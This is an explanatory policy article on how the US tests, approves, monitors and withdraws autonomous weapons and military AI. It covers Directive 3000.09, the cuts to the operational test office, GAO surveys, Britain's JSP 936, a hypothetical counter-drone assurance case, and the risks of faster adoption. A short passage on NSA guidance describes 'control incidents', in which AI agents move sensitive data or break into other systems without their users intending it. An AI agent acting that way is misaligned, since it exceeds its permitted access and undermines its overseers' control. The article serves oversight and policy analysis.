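Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. This rule applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so a service cannot avoid testing by buying a weapon through a faster route. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, attack the software repeatedly, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

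Autonomous weapons that are not exempt also need approval from three senior officials, twice. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. They have to verify the following points, among others:

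| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
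| Monitoring | Not on the list | A scheme exists to detect changes in the surroundings, the data and the way troops use the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review can stop a bad idea early, but the second depends on test results. Neither has a fixed pass mark. Testing has to meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the officials decide what that means for each weapon. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains no thresholds itself. It also calls for concrete, testable requirements for all the non-AI parts of a weapon, and for testable requirements for the AI that implement the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include being "traceable" and "governable". Someone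 has to define measurements for those terms before a tester can fail a weapon for not meeting them.

Fielding means putting a weapon, even a prototype, into operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. An army can therefore try 20 experimental drones in an exercise without the second approval, but it needs that approval before a unit takes them into combat.

### Exemptions, waivers and an overdue update

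Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels and fire only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a device that jams a drone's radio.

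Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies, both before development and again before fielding. This record is especially important for semi-autonomous weapons, because their exemption depends on how the military intends to use them. A software update that adds an autonomous mode to a drone ends its exemption, even if the drone looks the same. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but they can follow this rule only if they know that the update added the mode.

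In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a different section of the directive. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. An expiry date, perhaps six months away, would let troops have an urgently needed weapon while making sure someone eventually completes the review.

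All of this comes from the January 2023 text. The update that the White House ordered was due on 3 September, with annual reviews after that, according to CSIS. On 24 July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has changed the rules. When a revised text appears, the four exemptions and the phrase "regardless of the acquisition pathway" will deserve the closest reading. Deleting that phrase could exempt many weapons from the testing rules without changing the definition of an autonomous weapon.

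### Why testers should be independent

Developers want their system to pass, and they usually control how often they test it. Suppose a system must fail in fewer than 1% of trials but actually fails in exactly 1%. Completing 299 trials without a failure would support the claim that it meets the requirement at 95% confidence, and this system has a 5% chance of doing so. But if the developers make a trivial change after each failed attempt and start again, they have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. A report on the successful attempt alone would be accurate but would mislead the buyer, whereas an independent tester would count every attempt.

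The buyer's own programme managers have a similar problem, since a bad result can delay or end their programme. In 1983 Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is part of the Pentagon but sends lawmakers an annual report on major weapons. The office approves operational test plans for the weapons it oversees and judges whether the testing was adequate.

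Independent testers know less about the software than its developers do, and if they arrive late, they may find a design fault when it is expensive to fix. They can avoid much of this by working alongside the developers from the start, as GAO recommended in December 2025, provided that they still choose the final test cases and can report a failure without the programme manager's permission.

### Cuts to the operational test office

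In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by law. He expected to save $300 million a year and wrote that this work was slowing delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The order cut it to 30 posts, and the number later rose to 45.

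The cuts were uneven, as the staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

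The first column accounts for 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 probably belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. One of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Losing that directorate may matter for AI in particular, because the Pentagon has yet to make its promised update for generative models to its manual on operational tests of AI. Cyber assessment has nearly recovered, but land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts.

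The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about 2.5 programmes for each filled post before the cuts and now has about 3.8 for each authorised post. These ratios are only a rough guide to workload because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff. Some removals were routine. GAO found that the reasons included cancellations, mergers and completed tests, as well as the office's own decisions that oversight was no longer necessary.

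The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know. They said they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The office's oversight is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding new weapons quickly. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Its staff feared the services could use the route to avoid operational testing and live-fire testing, which checks how well weapons destroy targets and survive hits.

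The other 95 or so efforts may still have been tested, because the services have their own test organisations and Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons whether or not DOT&E oversees them. GAO's figures don't show how many of the 110 use AI. As Defense News points out, the report identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. But with fewer independent testers, it is less likely that anyone would find and document such a fault.

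Hegseth has openly accepted some of this risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. GAO acknowledged in its summary that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. An assessment of how the cuts affected testing could have supported the Pentagon's case. Congress asked for one within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, but the office had not submitted it by May.

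### Limited release and monitoring

Officials can approve a system for one unit or one base before they allow it everywhere. An even safer first stage is shadow use, in which the software runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Testers compare that output with the existing method's results and with what turned out to be true. They cannot learn from shadow use how operators behave when they rely on the software, so a limited release to a real crew should follow.

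A limited release reduces the harm from a fault but may not reveal it. If a fault appears once in 500 alerts and the trial base gets 20 alerts a week, an eight-week trial has only a 27% chance of revealing it. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the wider release.

Monitoring works best with a rule, written in advance, for when to stop using the system. For example, if software misidentified 2% of objects in tests, analysts might pick 50 of its answers at random each week and establish what the objects really were. If they found four or more errors, the unit would stop relying on the software and investigate.

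| True error rate | Chance that one week's sample triggers the rule | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as tested | 1.8% | 56 weeks |
| 4% | 14% | 7 weeks |
| 8% | 57% | Under 2 weeks |

The rule would cause a needless stop about once a year, which seems tolerable. It would catch a fourfold rise in errors quickly, but a doubling would take seven weeks on average to detect. If the software handled 5,000 objects a week, it would make about 700 extra errors in that time. Checking 200 answers a week, with the limit at nine errors, would shorten the average wait to about two and a half weeks with nearly the same rate of needless stops. The analysts would have four times as much work.

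The sample has to be random, because analysts who check only the objects that commanders decided to attack will never find the threats that the software dismissed. Where nobody can establish whether the software was right, the unit needs another safeguard, such as a narrower set of permitted uses. Civilian organisations also struggle to monitor AI after deployment. *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (Smith, 2026) describes a March 2026 report on these difficulties from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

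### What ten Pentagon projects planned

For its October 2026 report on responsible AI, GAO asked officials from ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. The projects included tools to recognise targets, process surveillance data and improve tactical decisions. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment. The other seven said someone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six officials had identified risks in operational use. Four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the department's six tenets for responsible AI.

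Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, as GAO cautioned. If GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%, or about 25 to 245 of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted. GAO did not choose them at random, so this range is only an illustration.

An official who does not know about monitoring may be working on an early design, or may have a colleague who does know. The seven who expected monitoring were describing plans. Some of those plans may have changed since the officials answered between June and August 2025, more than a year before the report came out.

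The survey shows that some project officials were unsure about something they should have settled early, since developers have to build in the recording equipment. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must have a monitoring scheme before it is fielded. The tenets that cover AI more generally come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction", though the Pentagon has signalled that staff should follow it (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

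The department also has few staff who could help. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it was being restructured. A working group meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of the ten organisations said collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had in that period. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the working group a charter and address the staffing problem, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

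### Updates, new theatres and withdrawal

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A hunting drone approved for European farmland would probably need one before it went to a desert coast, even with identical software. It would probably also need one if the enemy adopted a new kind of decoy that the original approval did not allow for. People can disagree about whether a change is substantial, and the service that wants to send the drone will often be the first to judge. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks.

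After the first full operational test, the owners of a weapon must also collect data and check that later changes, including smaller ones, have not weakened its critical safety features. Under the directive, they do this "as directed by" DOT&E, so the cuts to that office could affect weapons already in service as well as new ones.

A new version's average score is not enough to approve it. Suppose the old and new versions each identify 950 of 1,000 test vehicles correctly, but the new one has fixed 30 old errors and made 30 new ones, all of them on ambulances. Testers would see this only by comparing the two versions vehicle by vehicle. They also need new test cases for each version, because developers who see the same test repeatedly will end up designing for it. If the update changes the display or the timing of alerts, a crew also has to repeat its part of the test.

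Much of this comparison can run automatically, which makes frequent updates easier to manage. In March 2026 the Pentagon issued a request for an AI evaluation system. Such a system could rerun thousands of stored cases overnight and list every answer that changed, but it could not replace trials with real sensors, jammers and tired operators.

If an update goes wrong, the quickest remedy is usually to go back to the previous version. To do this, the unit needs a saved copy of the old software with its settings and data. Someone also has to test going back before it is needed, because the new version may have changed the format of a database so that the old one can no longer read it. The old version may also lack a defence against a trick the enemy has since learned, so going back would replace one known weakness with another.

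Withdrawal is a harder decision because troops lose the system altogether, as American forces largely did with Patriot in 2003. Directive 3000.09 does not set a failure rate that would force a withdrawal or an expiry date for an approval. A programme can set both, and can also name the officer who decides and the equipment that troops will use instead. Without a substitute, that officer will be under strong pressure to keep a bad system running. Retiring a system also includes removing its software from every vehicle and server, cancelling its access to networks, and keeping the records in case someone later investigates an attack.

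### How Britain's rules compare

Britain regulates military AI much more broadly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the whole department. It requires users and developers to follow national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability (AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*). It also covers the stages of a system's life. *Principles into Practice*, a tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, lists stages from development to monitoring and decommissioning and refers readers to JSP 936 for detail.

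The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations, from the Army to the Defence Infrastructure Organisation, have each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers submit a yearly statement on how their organisation governs AI, with evidence an auditor could check. They do not develop, test or certify systems. Project teams manage most risks and pass the more serious ones upwards.

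| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI throughout defence, including decision support and office software |
| Senior check | Three officials approve each weapon that is not exempt | One senior officer reports for each organisation |
| Timing | Before development, before fielding and after substantial changes | Every year |
| Subject of the check | A particular weapon | How an organisation governs its AI |

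The scope of the British policy, JSP 936, is better suited to present use because it would cover a targeting program like Maven, which the American directive does not. The British annual statement also makes each organisation review AI it has already adopted, while an American approval can stand indefinitely if nothing changes substantially.

An organisation with good governance can still have a bad system, so JSP 936 depends on good testing of each system. The British officers report on their own organisations, so their statements are not an independent check. The ministry calls its implementation of the directive "formative" and identifies gaps in skills, data management and governance. A few organisations reported that they were not yet using AI. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and describes practical difficulties in implementing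 them.

The two sets of rules would work well together. A country could adopt the scope and yearly reporting of the British rules, and add American-style approval for each system that helps decide whom or what to attack.

### An assurance case for a counter-drone system

The British ministry describes assurance as gathering evidence and "structuring it into a logical argument". The resulting document, an assurance case, explains why a system is acceptable for a stated use, giving the evidence for each claim and any gaps in that evidence. An assurance case is especially useful when approval has to be quick. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons against drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues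 new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November he reissued the guidance with corrections (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Consider a hypothetical gun that defends a staffed base against small attack drones. Software combines radar and camera data, selects drones and fires unless the operator stops it. As a supervised defence of a staffed base, the gun needs no senior review under Directive 3000.09, but it still has to pass its tests, and the base commander still has to decide how to use it. The commander receives this summary for software version 2.1:

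| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gun stops most attacking drones | It stopped 108 of 120 target drones, flown by an independent test team by day, at night and in rain |
| It rarely selects anything else | It selected none of 3,000 separate tracks of birds, friendly drones and aircraft |
| Operators can stop a wrong engagement in time | Ordinary crews stopped all 59 planted errors, with working radar and communications |

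The first result is consistent with a true success rate of about 83% to 95%. With 95% confidence, the second rules out an average error rate above 1 in 1,000, and the third rules out more than 1 in 20 errors going unstopped. These figures make the gun look ready for use.

The gap is in the details of the second claim. A nearby hospital's helicopter passes low over the base's perimeter twice a day, but only 30 of the 3,000 tracks were of helicopters flying that low. Thirty tracks without an error rule out only an error rate above 9.5%. At that rate, a gun left in automatic mode would wrongly select the helicopter about 69 times in a year's 730 flights. If operators failed to stop one selection in 20, the gun would fire at the helicopter three or four times a year. The true numbers are probably far lower, but nobody has the evidence to show it.

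The commander therefore approves the gun with a restriction. Inside the helicopter's flight corridor, it may fire only when the operator approves the target, but everywhere else it may fire unless stopped. The gun's software enforces the boundary, and testers check that it does so using recorded tracks just inside and just outside the corridor.

The restriction makes the base easier to attack, because an enemy who learns about the corridor can send drones along it. One operator may not have time to approve a shot at every drone in a group, so the base might station a second operator or a jammer there.

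Collecting enough data to lift the restriction would take about four years at two flights a day. Testers need 2,995 clean tracks to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for the helicopter, and they have 30. A faster way to ease the restriction would be to have the hospital announce each flight by radio, so that the gun holds fire in the corridor only while the helicopter is near. Testers would then have to examine different failures, such as an unannounced emergency flight or a false announcement from the enemy.

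The case should also list the conditions under which it is valid. This one covers version 2.1, at this base, with radar and communications working. If the enemy starts jamming, the evidence for the third claim no longer applies, and the crew should switch the whole gun to approval mode until testers have repeated the trial under jamming. Approval mode could leave the base unable to stop a large attack, so the commander should ask for that trial before the gun arrives.

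## Whether faster adoption increases the need for testing and oversight

The base commander in the last example could refuse the counter-drone gun until testers have tried it under jamming, but drones might attack the base in the meantime. Armed forces face this choice with every new system, and the US government has decided to adopt AI faster. Critics say speed makes testing and oversight more necessary. An army that adopts AI quickly uses it more often before anyone finds its faults, has less time to train operators, changes models more often and spreads the same fault across many units.

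### How failures grow with use

Suppose a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 uses of a program. Users notice the first failure, and engineers take 14 days to repair the fault while everyone keeps using the software. If p is the chance of failure per use, u the number of uses a day and R the repair time in days, then:

expected failures before the repair = 1 + p × u × R

The 1 is the failure that reveals the fault. At 500 uses a day, the 14 days of repair add 0.7 failures, for a total of 1.7. At 5,000 uses a day, the repair period adds seven, for a total of eight. Heavier use reveals the fault sooner, after two days on average instead of 20, but more failures occur while engineers repair it. To keep the total at 1.7 with ten times as much use, the engineers would have to finish in 1.4 days.

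If users report only one failure in five, then on average five failures have occurred by the time of the first report, so the 1 in the formula becomes a 5.

| | 500 uses a day | 5,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Users report every failure, 14-day repair | 1.7 | 8 |
| Users report one failure in five, 14-day repair | 5.7 | 12 |
| Users report every failure, 2-day repair | 1.1 | 2 |
| Users report one failure in five, 2-day repair | 5.1 | 6 |

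If nobody ever reports a failure, the fault causes about 18 failures a year at the slower pace and 183 at the faster one.

Units can also stop using the software before engineers have repaired it. If they stop within a day of the first report, the expected total at 5,000 uses a day falls from 8 to 1.5. Someone needs the authority to order units to stop, but in November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The office in charge of Maven had just become the Super Intelligence Office, because President Trump has ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its website now names only two officials. Units may know whom to call even if the public does not, but an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts in the office were empty.

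Frequent model changes make it harder for operators to learn how the software fails. An operator who checks 20 outputs a day sees 600 in a month. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 times, 55% of operators will see no error in that month, and a new model may then replace the one they were getting used to. Training could show them typical errors in advance, but *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is still creating some "very basic" required AI training.

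New models can also introduce faults. If each version has one fault like the one above, an army that uses the model 5,000 times a day would have eight failures a year with annual versions and 96 with monthly ones. This estimate is pessimistic because new versions also remove old faults, but nobody knows the net effect until testers compare the old and new versions.

Shared software can make units fail together, even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 units use 100 different programs, each with an independent 1% chance of failing against a new decoy. One unit fails on average, and the chance that more than five fail is below 0.1%. If all 100 use the same program, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every unit fails at once. An enemy then needs to find only one weakness to defeat them all. But a single repair can also protect all 100 units, provided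 the update reaches them.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy does not define the term or estimate either risk.

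Under the strategy, the Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It must also report monthly on how fast its main projects deploy their systems. One of those projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules. A new board can waive any requirement not in a statute.

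The board's waiver power could matter a great deal because Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute. The board may be unable to override the directive because it has its own waiver procedure, but the strategy makes no exception for the directive. The board cannot waive the law that requires the Pentagon's test office to approve operational test plans for major weapons programmes.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by adoption rate rather than reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact" and criteria for robust experiments. But it does not require a failure rate, so a project could double its use of AI and report success without counting the failures that came with it. The monthly reports could easily include the number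 of failures and the time from the first failure until the system was stopped or repaired.

### What delay costs

Supporters of faster adoption have a strong case, because soldiers can die while a system that would have protected them is still being tested. Old systems have faults too, such as the outdated records behind the Minab strike. Officials who reject a new tool are seldom blamed for the harm the old one causes.

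Hegseth has tried to correct that imbalance for anti-drone weapons. His September memo told officials to treat slow approvals as an operational risk, and the November version requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent reported. This is a good idea if they also record the risk of acting. Otherwise officials have to explain delaying a dangerous weapon but not approving one. Hegseth's plan to cut network security approvals from months to days or weeks is easier to defend, because it applies only to "tested, validated systems" (Vincent's October report).

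Whether a test is worth the wait depends on how much good the system does. Suppose testers could run 3,000 trials in the 30 days before release, giving them a 26% chance of finding the fault described above. On average, the test would prevent 2.1 failures if the system is used 5,000 times a day and 0.4 if it is used 500 times a day. If each failure kills five people, the test would save about ten lives at the higher rate of use and two at the lower.

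But at the faster pace, a 30-day delay also means 150,000 fewer uses. If the software saves one life in every 100,000 uses, waiting means 1.5 fewer lives saved, and the test is worthwhile. If it saves one in every 5,000, waiting means 30 fewer lives saved and does more harm than good. The harm and benefit of waiting are equal if the software saves one life per 14,500 uses at the faster pace, or one per 6,800 at the slower. Faster adoption therefore increases the test's benefit nearly fivefold and the harm from waiting tenfold.

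This result weakens the critics' argument, but only for tests that delay a useful system. With ten such faults instead of one, the software would have to save ten times as many lives to justify skipping the test. Nobody can do this calculation for a real system without a trial to measure how much it helps.

A staged release often does better than either extreme. Suppose the army allows 500 uses a day for the first 30 days and then moves to 5,000. If a failure appears in the first month, the limit stays at 500 until engineers repair the fault. The first month has a 78% chance of revealing the fault, and the expected number of failures falls from 8 to 3.1, compared with 5.9 under the 30-day test before release. However, failures in the first month affect real people. The plan also depends on honest reporting. If only one failure in five is reported, the chance of discovering the fault in the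 first month falls to 26%.

#### What Ukraine shows about field use

Some faults appear only in combat. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that the American Excalibur shell, which steers by satellite navigation, was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The results of a six-month test would have been out of date by the time they were reported. Excalibur does not depend on AI, but an enemy can also adapt to systems that do. The chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio acknowledged in 2024 that its drones had not done well at the front, where Russian jamming was much heavier than the company had designed for. Its engineers used that experience in designing the next model.

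Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons in September and concluded that armed forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The evidence supports this for radio links and navigation. Operators notice at once when a jammed drone crashes, and they can tell the manufacturer the same day. But they may never learn that a drone hit a farmer's truck instead of an army one, particularly if the video cuts out on impact. Fast updates then don't help, because nobody has reported the error. Rapid updating that works well for radios at the front could therefore fail for target selection in a town.

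Supporters of faster adoption also argue, correctly, that opponents will not wait. But fielding a system early is an advantage only if troops trust it enough to keep using it, and American forces lost that trust in the Patriot air defense system in 2003.

### What NSPM-11 ordered

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires all AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval.

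The memorandum also set deadlines for the work that would make those demands testable. A plan for computing resources, which was supposed to include a test range for national security AI, was due on 3 September. A joint strategy for managing AI risks, a set of standard test methods and a training curriculum were due on 3 October.

No test-range plan, risk strategy or test methods appear to be public. Officials may still have delivered them on time, because the White House required publication of the test methods only "where appropriate" and after a review. If secret methods exist, cleared contractors may be able to use them, but outside researchers cannot check their quality.

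The nearest public document, issued on 20 October by the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, lists ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend. The NSA's announcement (2026) gives the examples of an agent that moves sensitive data or breaks into other systems, and especially emphasizes incidents during testing. The practices help testers contain a dangerous model but do not establish whether a model is good enough to rank targets, and the announcement does not mention NSPM-11.

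Experts disagree about what Trump's national security AI memorandum prioritizes. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards instead of trading one for the other. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 weapons directive as a Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration than the rhetoric suggests, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the parts on accountability.

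Nguyen's reading fits the text better. In practice, though, officials can buy a new model much faster than they can build a test range, so adoption will get ahead of testing unless they delay adoption. The memorandum does not require them to finish the test methods before adopting new models.

### Plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command that Hegseth announced on 30 September would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service, including over procurement. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also form its own component command.

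Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Project Agincourt team preparing the command, wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". They will nevertheless measure success by how quickly troops can widely use a solution to a problem in the field, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That measure is better than counting completed paperwork, but they also need to measure whether the solution still works a month later.

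On 30 November the two leaders set their first deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists:

- guidance to the armed forces, and directions to the services on career fields for robotics, by 4 December;
- talks with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December;
- a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027;
- initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

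None of these is about testing. The memo is only one page long, so the omission proves little, but the structure of the command makes independent testing especially important. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", which would let troops who find a fault get it repaired without waiting for a distant programme office. But the organisation that chose a drone would also judge how well it performed. A test director who reports to someone outside the command could reduce this conflict of interest, and would be easiest to appoint now, before the command has its own procedures.

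### Does testing slow weapons down?

American weapons arrive slowly. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, compared with 10 years for the 82 programmes it examined in 2019. Programme managers often blame the delays on problems that testers discover. In its December 2025 report on weapons testing, GAO responds that tests often just reveal the unrealistic assumptions with which a programme began.

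GAO recommends that the Pentagon adopt four practices of leading companies: involving testers when a product is first planned, testing it in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of it, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases already include parts of this approach, but its rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending, mostly do not. GAO also reviewed planning documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that the programmes had adopted the practices.

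Some of the delay comes from procedure, not the tests themselves. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until the final report was signed. Suppose signing takes six weeks and a weapon goes through four rounds of tests. Sharing each result the day it appears would save up to 24 weeks without cutting any tests.

GAO's report does not measure how much time early testing would save, and it covers weapons in general, with no separate estimate for AI. It is still evidence that the Pentagon need not choose between speed and testing. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. GAO's findings support modernising the infrastructure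 but give no reason to expect that reducing oversight will save much time.

### Which tests can go faster

| Test | How to speed it up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning stored cases | Use many computers at once | Establishing the right answers for new cases |
| Simulated missions | Use many computers at once | Live trials to validate the simulation |
| Live flights | Add aircraft and test ranges | Waiting for snow, fog or another season |
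| Trials with crews | Test several crews at once | Full shifts, and weeks of use before habits form |
| Attacks by a red team | Automate the search for digital attacks | Designing each attack around the latest repair |

Simulation can save a lot of time in the early rounds of testing. The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more trials this way, including in weather the real range does not have that day.

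A hypothetical drone might need one day of tests on stored cases, 30 days of live flights, 20 days of crew trials, and 26 days in which a red team attacks the system and engineers repair it. Done one after another, these tasks take 77 days. If teams work at the same time and the flights use three ranges instead of one, all four tasks can be finished in 26 days, the length of the red team's work. Testers then need about six more days to repeat the stored cases and some flights on the repaired version, for a total of about 32. More money would not shorten this schedule much, because the red team has to wait for engineers to make each repair before attacking it.

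Crew trials are the most tempting tests to cut, and probably the most dangerous ones to lose. Ten crews can make as many decisions in one day as one crew makes in ten, but a one-day trial can't show whether people stop checking the software after two weeks without an error. If a language model has to be in service within 30 days, testers could finish the stored cases in the first few days and use the remaining weeks for crew trials. The army could then deploy the model on time for writing reports, and keep it out of targeting until the crew trials are complete.

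### Rules graded by consequence

That arrangement depends on treating uses differently according to the harm they could do. A uniform rule wastes effort on harmless software. Suppose testers have 400 weeks for 100 systems, 80 of which could do little harm. A uniform rule gives each system four weeks. If the 80 get one week each, the other 20 can have 16 weeks each.

| Use | If it fails | What should come before wide use |
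|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | A clerk has to correct it | Spot checks |
| Predicting when aircraft parts will wear out | An aircraft could crash | A period alongside normal inspections |
| Ranking targets | Troops could attack the wrong building | Crew trials with planted errors, then release to one headquarters |
| Selecting and attacking targets | A weapon could kill the wrong people before anyone reacts | Live trials under jamming and deception, with limits on area and time |

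Delaying low-risk uses of AI means losing real benefits. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that AI can produce contracts in hours instead of weeks and predict maintenance problems earlier, and that a shrinking workforce needs the help. Contracts are a good candidate for fast adoption. Maintenance is a harder case because software that cancels inspections could cause a crash, though software that only suggests extra inspections is fairly safe.

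*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an article from the National Defense University, proposes a similar scale. It would give more latitude to systems that gather and classify information and require immediate human approval for designating and attacking targets. But information software can be as dangerous as a weapon when its output feeds a target list, as the outdated record of the Minab school did. And some defensive weapons, such as a ship's gun, cannot wait for approval. It would be safer to grade each system by the most serious decision its output can influence, and to let commanders set limits in advance where there is no time for approval.

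A uniform rule is harder to evade than one that grades systems by risk. Under a graded rule, managers in a hurry will want their system in the lowest category, and harmless software can become dangerous when somebody connects it to a targeting system. An official outside the programme should therefore assign the category, and any new connection should prompt a review.

Some requirements should not depend on the category. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges that autonomy has advantages, including when communications fail, but calls for Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. A legal minimum would have a clear benefit over Pentagon policy because the board created in January could not waive it, but Congress would be slow to correct a badly written rule. A requirement to show in trials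 that crews can stop planted errors in time would be harder to treat as a formality than a required signature, and it would still make sense after the AI model changes.
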